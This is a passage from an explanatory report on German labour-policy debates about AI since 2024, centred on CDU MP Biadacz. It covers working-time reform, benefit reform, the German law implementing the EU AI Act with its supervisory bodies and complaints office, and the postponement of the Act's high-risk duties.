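Suchy said some companies already did much of this voluntarily and used a traffic-light system to decide how closely to examine each application. He thought guidelines and a few model firms would never reach most medium-sized companies, so good practice had to become binding. He also expected better arrangements within firms to reduce the supervisory authority's workload. But the DGB was still working on how to put its proposals into legal language, which made it hard to judge what they would cost a small employer.

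Nicole Büttner-Thiel, deputy chair of the German start-up association, wanted as few additional national rules as possible. She argued that most founders aim for the whole European market from the start and that differing national rules would hold them back. She also said a start-up's first five employees should build a good product rather than work on compliance.

She objected to national rules in general and did not address labour law specifically. Her objection is strongest against extra requirements for products, which the Act already largely rules out. Employers already have to follow the labour law of each country where they employ people. Different national assessments could still burden a start-up indirectly, because its customers would ask for different information in each country. A common form might reduce that burden, but nobody at the hearing proposed one.

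Biadacz did not speak at the hearing. Kemmer asked the questions for the CDU/CSU, which covered the testing of high-risk systems, the choice of supervisory authority, qualified staff and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out AI under supervision. She said the planned supervisory structure made even people who had worked on the subject for years dizzy. She did not ask about the leeway for labour law. Zorn again raised it, this time with Suchy.

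The coalition broke up in November 2024. It had drafted an employee data law but not passed it, and left the decision on any further protection for workers to the next Bundestag.

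## In the governing majority: AI supervision, work and digital sovereignty since 2025

The February 2025 election brought the CDU/CSU back into government with the SPD, and Biadacz became his parliamentary group's speaker on labour and social affairs. The new coalition had to decide who would enforce the AI Act in Germany and whether employees would get more protection than the Act requires.

Biadacz himself has mostly talked about working time and welfare benefits. We know of no detailed statement by him on AI since spring 2025, and he did not mention it in either of the two contributions described below. He has given other speeches this term, on pensions for example, so he may have discussed AI elsewhere.

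### Working time and the exchange with Anne Zerr

On 17 October 2025 the Bundestag debated a motion by the Left to keep the eight-hour day, cap the working week at 40 hours and make employers record working time. The coalition wanted to replace the daily limit with a weekly one. Anne Zerr, speaking for the Left, warned of 12-hour days and called for stronger co-determination over working hours.

Biadacz responded with a short intervention, a comment by a member after someone else's speech. According to the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 35. Sitzung* (2025), he argued that a weekly limit would let employees, employers and unions agree on more flexible hours. He then asked Zerr whether production jobs in Germany mattered to her. He said his parents, who had worked on the assembly line at Mercedes-Benz, had cared that the unions won many of their demands, but also that employers could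 create jobs. He wanted to keep and expand jobs in research and development too.

Zerr replied that making everyone work longer does not save jobs. She wanted to strengthen co-determination within firms and stop employers from demanding up to 13 hours a day (the most EU law allows, since it requires 11 hours of rest) without employees having a say. Biadacz had not responded to her call, though his colleague Sandra Carstensen (CDU) had promised earlier in the debate that co-determination would remain untouched. Neither Biadacz nor Zerr mentioned AI.

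Their dispute still matters for AI at work because, under a weekly limit, a logistics firm's shift-planning program could give a driver 12 hours on Monday, when most parcels arrive, and four on Friday. That might suit a driver who wants a long weekend, but not one who has to collect a child from nursery at five on Monday. The works council's say over shift times would matter more because the law would rule out fewer schedules.

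Biadacz seemed to trust unions and employers to find good arrangements themselves. The SPD was more hesitant. Bernd Rützel (SPD) pointed out that a building worker can already work 60 hours in a week. He also warned against taking only the convenient parts of European law, which gives employers less time than German law to balance out long hours.

### Job losses and training

In January 2026 the Bundestag first debated the coalition's bill to replace the *Bürgergeld*, the basic benefit for people who can work but have too little income. Biadacz called the *Bürgergeld* a failure. The Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 53. Sitzung* (2026) records that he wanted a binding counselling interview at which the job centre shows people ways into work and offers them training. But he wanted job placement to come first again, and he said people who refuse to work should expect to lose all their cash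 benefits.

Sylvia Rietenberg (Greens) objected that only about a quarter of vacancies are open to people without a vocational qualification. She argued that when placing people quickly takes priority over everything else, they often end up in a temporary, badly paid job and then back at the job centre.

Neither of them was talking about AI, but whether placement or training comes first would affect people who lose their jobs to it. If a program takes over most of an accounts clerk's work, the job centre might quickly find her a similar post that is later automated too. Retraining her as a care worker would take years, but the new job might last longer. In 2020 Biadacz had praised AI for being able to tailor training to each learner. In this speech he treated training as one of the offers at the interview and did not say when it should take priority over a vacant job.

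The government expects AI to change jobs more than it destroys them. On 3 November 2026, it and the Federal Employment Agency rejected warnings of mass job losses, according to the Rhein-Zeitung's *Regierung und BA sehen Job-Chancen durch KI* (2026). A week later, the agency's head, Andrea Nahles, forecast that 800,000 jobs will disappear because of AI within 15 years, while about as many new ones emerge (Rhein-Zeitung, *Nahles*, 2026).

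That would be around 53,000 lost jobs a year, a small number for a country with about 46 million people in work. But a 15-year forecast is very uncertain when the technology changes this fast, and people who lose the old jobs may not be able to do the new ones. Nahles's forecast is also less optimistic than Biadacz's 2020 speech, in which he expected AI to create a great many new jobs.

The coalition partners disagree about regulation. Bärbel Bas (SPD), then labour minister, told the re:publica conference in 2026 that Germany should not leave its future to "some tech bros". According to *Ministerin Bas*, an article on the trade site handwerk.com, she wanted AI regulated and its profits taxed, and expected more debates about this with her coalition partner.

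### AI in welfare administration

The Federal Employment Agency (Bundesagentur für Arbeit), which runs most job centres together with local authorities, has a strong reason of its own to use AI. In its 2024 presentation *KI für das Gemeinwohl*, it expected retirements to reduce its staff by more than a third, from about 93,800 full-time positions in 2022 to 57,800 in 2032. Meanwhile, Biadacz wants job centres to hold binding interviews with the people they support.

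Karsten Wildberger, the minister for digital affairs and state modernisation, promised the Bundestag in October 2025 that AI would noticeably improve public services. He also wanted to make the administration eight percent leaner by the end of the term. One of his projects, the Work-and-Stay Agency, is a platform meant to speed up the immigration of skilled workers, an issue Biadacz has long worked on. Wildberger did not say whether the platform would use AI.

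The risk depends on which task the job centre gives the software. A program that summarises a file before an interview saves the adviser time, and the adviser can still ask the person about anything that looks wrong. Using software to recommend cutting someone's benefits is far more dangerous. The AI Act classes software that authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits as high-risk.

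Speaking about the benefit cuts in the January debate, Armin Grau (Greens) said that more than a third of recipients have mental health problems, and that job centres do not always have these on file. A program that relied on the files could fail in such cases, because they would show three missed appointments but no illness. An adviser could miss the illness too, but might notice signs of it in conversation. We know of no statement by Biadacz on whether job centres should use AI for these decisions.

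### The implementing act

Germany needed its own law to name the authorities that enforce the AI Act. The Bundestag first debated the government's bill on 20 March 2026. Three days later, its committee for digital affairs and state modernisation heard ten experts.

The act makes the Federal Network Agency the main supervisor, responsible wherever no specialised authority is. The agency also takes complaints from the public, advises companies and runs at least one regulatory sandbox. A coordination and competence centre within the agency helps the other authorities with difficult cases.

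| AI system | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| An engineering firm's program for ranking applicants | Federal Network Agency |
| A bank's program for assessing borrowers | BaFin, the financial regulator |
| An insurance broker's program for advising customers | Federal Network Agency |
| A machine with an AI safety function | The authorities for machine safety, with help from the coordination centre |
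| Software in a federal state's own administration | An authority named by that state |

BaFin is responsible only for AI directly connected with regulated financial business. If a bank also used AI to choose its staff, the Federal Network Agency would presumably supervise that program, so one company may have to deal with two authorities.

The complaints office may prove the most useful part of the act for employees and applicants. Someone who suspects that a program unfairly rejected her application can complain there without knowing which authority is responsible, because the office can forward her complaint. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) clarifies that the supervisors must also enforce the right to an explanation of individual decisions. The act deals with authorities, cooperation and fines, but does not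 add the employee rights that the DGB requested at the 2024 hearing.

The committee changed the bill on 10 June, at the coalition's request. The main changes were:

- The coordination centre can offer training and non-binding advice on inspections on its own initiative, including on the risk of discrimination.
- A new committee of federal and state authorities discusses actual cases so that they interpret the rules in similar ways.
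- The complaints system must be accessible and easy to use.
- The government must review the supervisory structure within 18 months and again within three years. The second review has to consider the views of unions and employers, among others.

The Labour Committee also voted on the bill that day. The CDU/CSU and SPD supported it, and the AfD, Greens and Left opposed it. The Left had abstained in the lead committee.

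The Bundestag passed the act on the evening of 11 June. The CDU/CSU and SPD voted for it and the three opposition groups against, according to *Bundestag passes AI law* on the IT news site heise. We know of no individual vote or statement by Biadacz on the act. His group's support in the Labour Committee probably reflects the work of the group he leads, but we can't infer his view of any particular clause from it. We also have no confirmed date for when the act took effect.

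### Objections to the act

The Greens thought the supervision was too weak and lacked staff, clear responsibilities and real independence. They also complained that the government had taken until March 2026 to present a bill. Their 21-point resolution called for a public register of AI in the federal administration, an independent advisory board and deadlines for handling complaints. They also wanted data protection authorities to write binding guidelines for the AI supervisors. The CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD rejected the resolution in the lead committee.

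The organisation AlgorithmWatch also criticised the lack of a mandatory register. A register could help job centre clients, who may not suspect that software played a part in a decision. A complaints office is of little use to them if they don't suspect this. The register that the committee added to the bill would not help them because it covers high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply, and is not public.

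A special chamber at the Federal Network Agency supervises some especially sensitive uses of AI. The Left doubted that the chamber was independent enough to meet the AI Act's requirements, because the agency's leadership also runs it. Data protection authorities had wanted to supervise particularly sensitive systems themselves.

Businesses worried more about divided powers. Bitkom warned that authorities in different federal states might judge the same AI system differently. The AfD counted six federal and 16 state authorities and spoke of a new *Wasserkopf*, the word Biadacz had used for the labour ministry's think tank in 2023. The party put the additional cost at €49 million a year. This matches the National Regulatory Control Council's figures, reported by heise, of €15.9 million for the federal government and €33.1 million for the states.

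The government answered that the responsibilities of the Federal Network Agency could be clearly separated from those of authorities such as BaFin. The CDU/CSU argued that the act brought expertise together and used existing authorities, so no new bureaucracy was needed. It did not see supervision and innovation as conflicting.

This is a reasonable answer on BaFin, because the dividing line is fairly easy to apply, but it does not address Bitkom's concern about the states. The new federal-state committee should help, though its discussions are not binding. In 2023 the CDU/CSU called for uniform enforcement across the EU, but in government it has accepted a structure that cannot guarantee this even within Germany. This is partly because the constitution leaves the states in charge of much of their own administration. The coalition still describes a "one-stop shop" as a goal.

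### The postponement of the high-risk duties

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 as part of its digital omnibus package. In spring 2026, negotiators for the EU governments and the European Parliament agreed to postpone the duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

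When the Bundestag's committee finished its work in June, the EU governments had approved the package in principle, but the legislative process was not over. That process seems to have finished in time, since *Henning Beck und KI* (Januschewsky, 2026), a consultant's article for small firms, describes a change from the same package as having applied since July 2026. The change concerns the duty to make sure that staff understand AI. Employers now have to take measures to promote this understanding but need not guarantee a particular level. The engineering firm might therefore send its recruiters on a course without having to prove that each of them has mastered the subject.

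The delay gives the firm another 16 months before it must follow the AI Act's rules on its ranking program. Until then, the Act does not require the firm to tell applicants about the ranking or to have trained people supervise the program. Anti-discrimination law still applies, data protection law still restricts fully automated decisions, and the works council keeps its rights. The AI Act's ban on inferring employees' emotions has applied since February 2025.

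Applicants at a firm without a works council lose the most from the delay, because nobody can negotiate over the program on the staff's behalf. The delay may also have effects long after 2027, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A provider could sell its ranking program in 2027 and avoid many of the duties for years. Systems intended for public authorities, such as software that assesses benefit claims, must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

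There are reasonable arguments for waiting. Companies need technical standards to know how to test a program for bias, and the standards were late. Without a delay, smaller firms in particular would have had to pay lawyers to guess what the law meant. The Left still wanted the German government to oppose any postponement or weakening of the rules in Brussels.

Engineering companies also benefit because the package moves machinery into the part of the AI Act where a product's own safety law takes precedence. The Commission has until August 2028 to add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules. This partly meets the CDU/CSU's 2023 demand to avoid double regulation. The safety of workers near such machines will depend on how strict the new requirements are. Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health will continue to advise the responsible authorities.

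### Digital sovereignty and advanced AI

We know of no statement by Biadacz on digital sovereignty or on losing control over advanced AI, and of no speech by him in the Bundestag's AI debate of 25 September 2026. He comes nearest to digital sovereignty when he says he wants to keep Germany and Europe among the leading places for innovation, and to keep research and production jobs in Germany. But a country can have many such jobs and still depend on foreign technology. For example, an engineering firm in Böblingen might employ hundreds of developers who all work with an American model, and it would be in trouble if the supplier doubled the price or withdrew the model.

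The CDU/CSU group has treated this dependence mainly as an economic problem, for example in its 2023 motion on the AI Act. In the *Hambacher Positionen zu Wirtschaft und KI* (2025), the CDU/CSU groups in the European, federal and state parliaments committed themselves to growth, investment and competitiveness.

The Greens put more emphasis on open technology and the public sector. In their June 2026 resolution, they wanted the measures promoting innovation to explicitly include the open-source community, so that it could help develop "sovereign" AI systems. Open-source software lets a public authority inspect the program and change suppliers more easily. The Greens also wanted schools, universities and public offices to have the money, infrastructure and training to comply with the AI Act while preserving digital sovereignty.

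The two approaches are compatible, since a public office can only choose a European supplier if a good one exists. The CDU/CSU voted against the Greens' resolution, but the committee voted on all 21 points together, including a ban on biometric identification in public spaces. The vote therefore does not show that the CDU/CSU opposed these particular demands.
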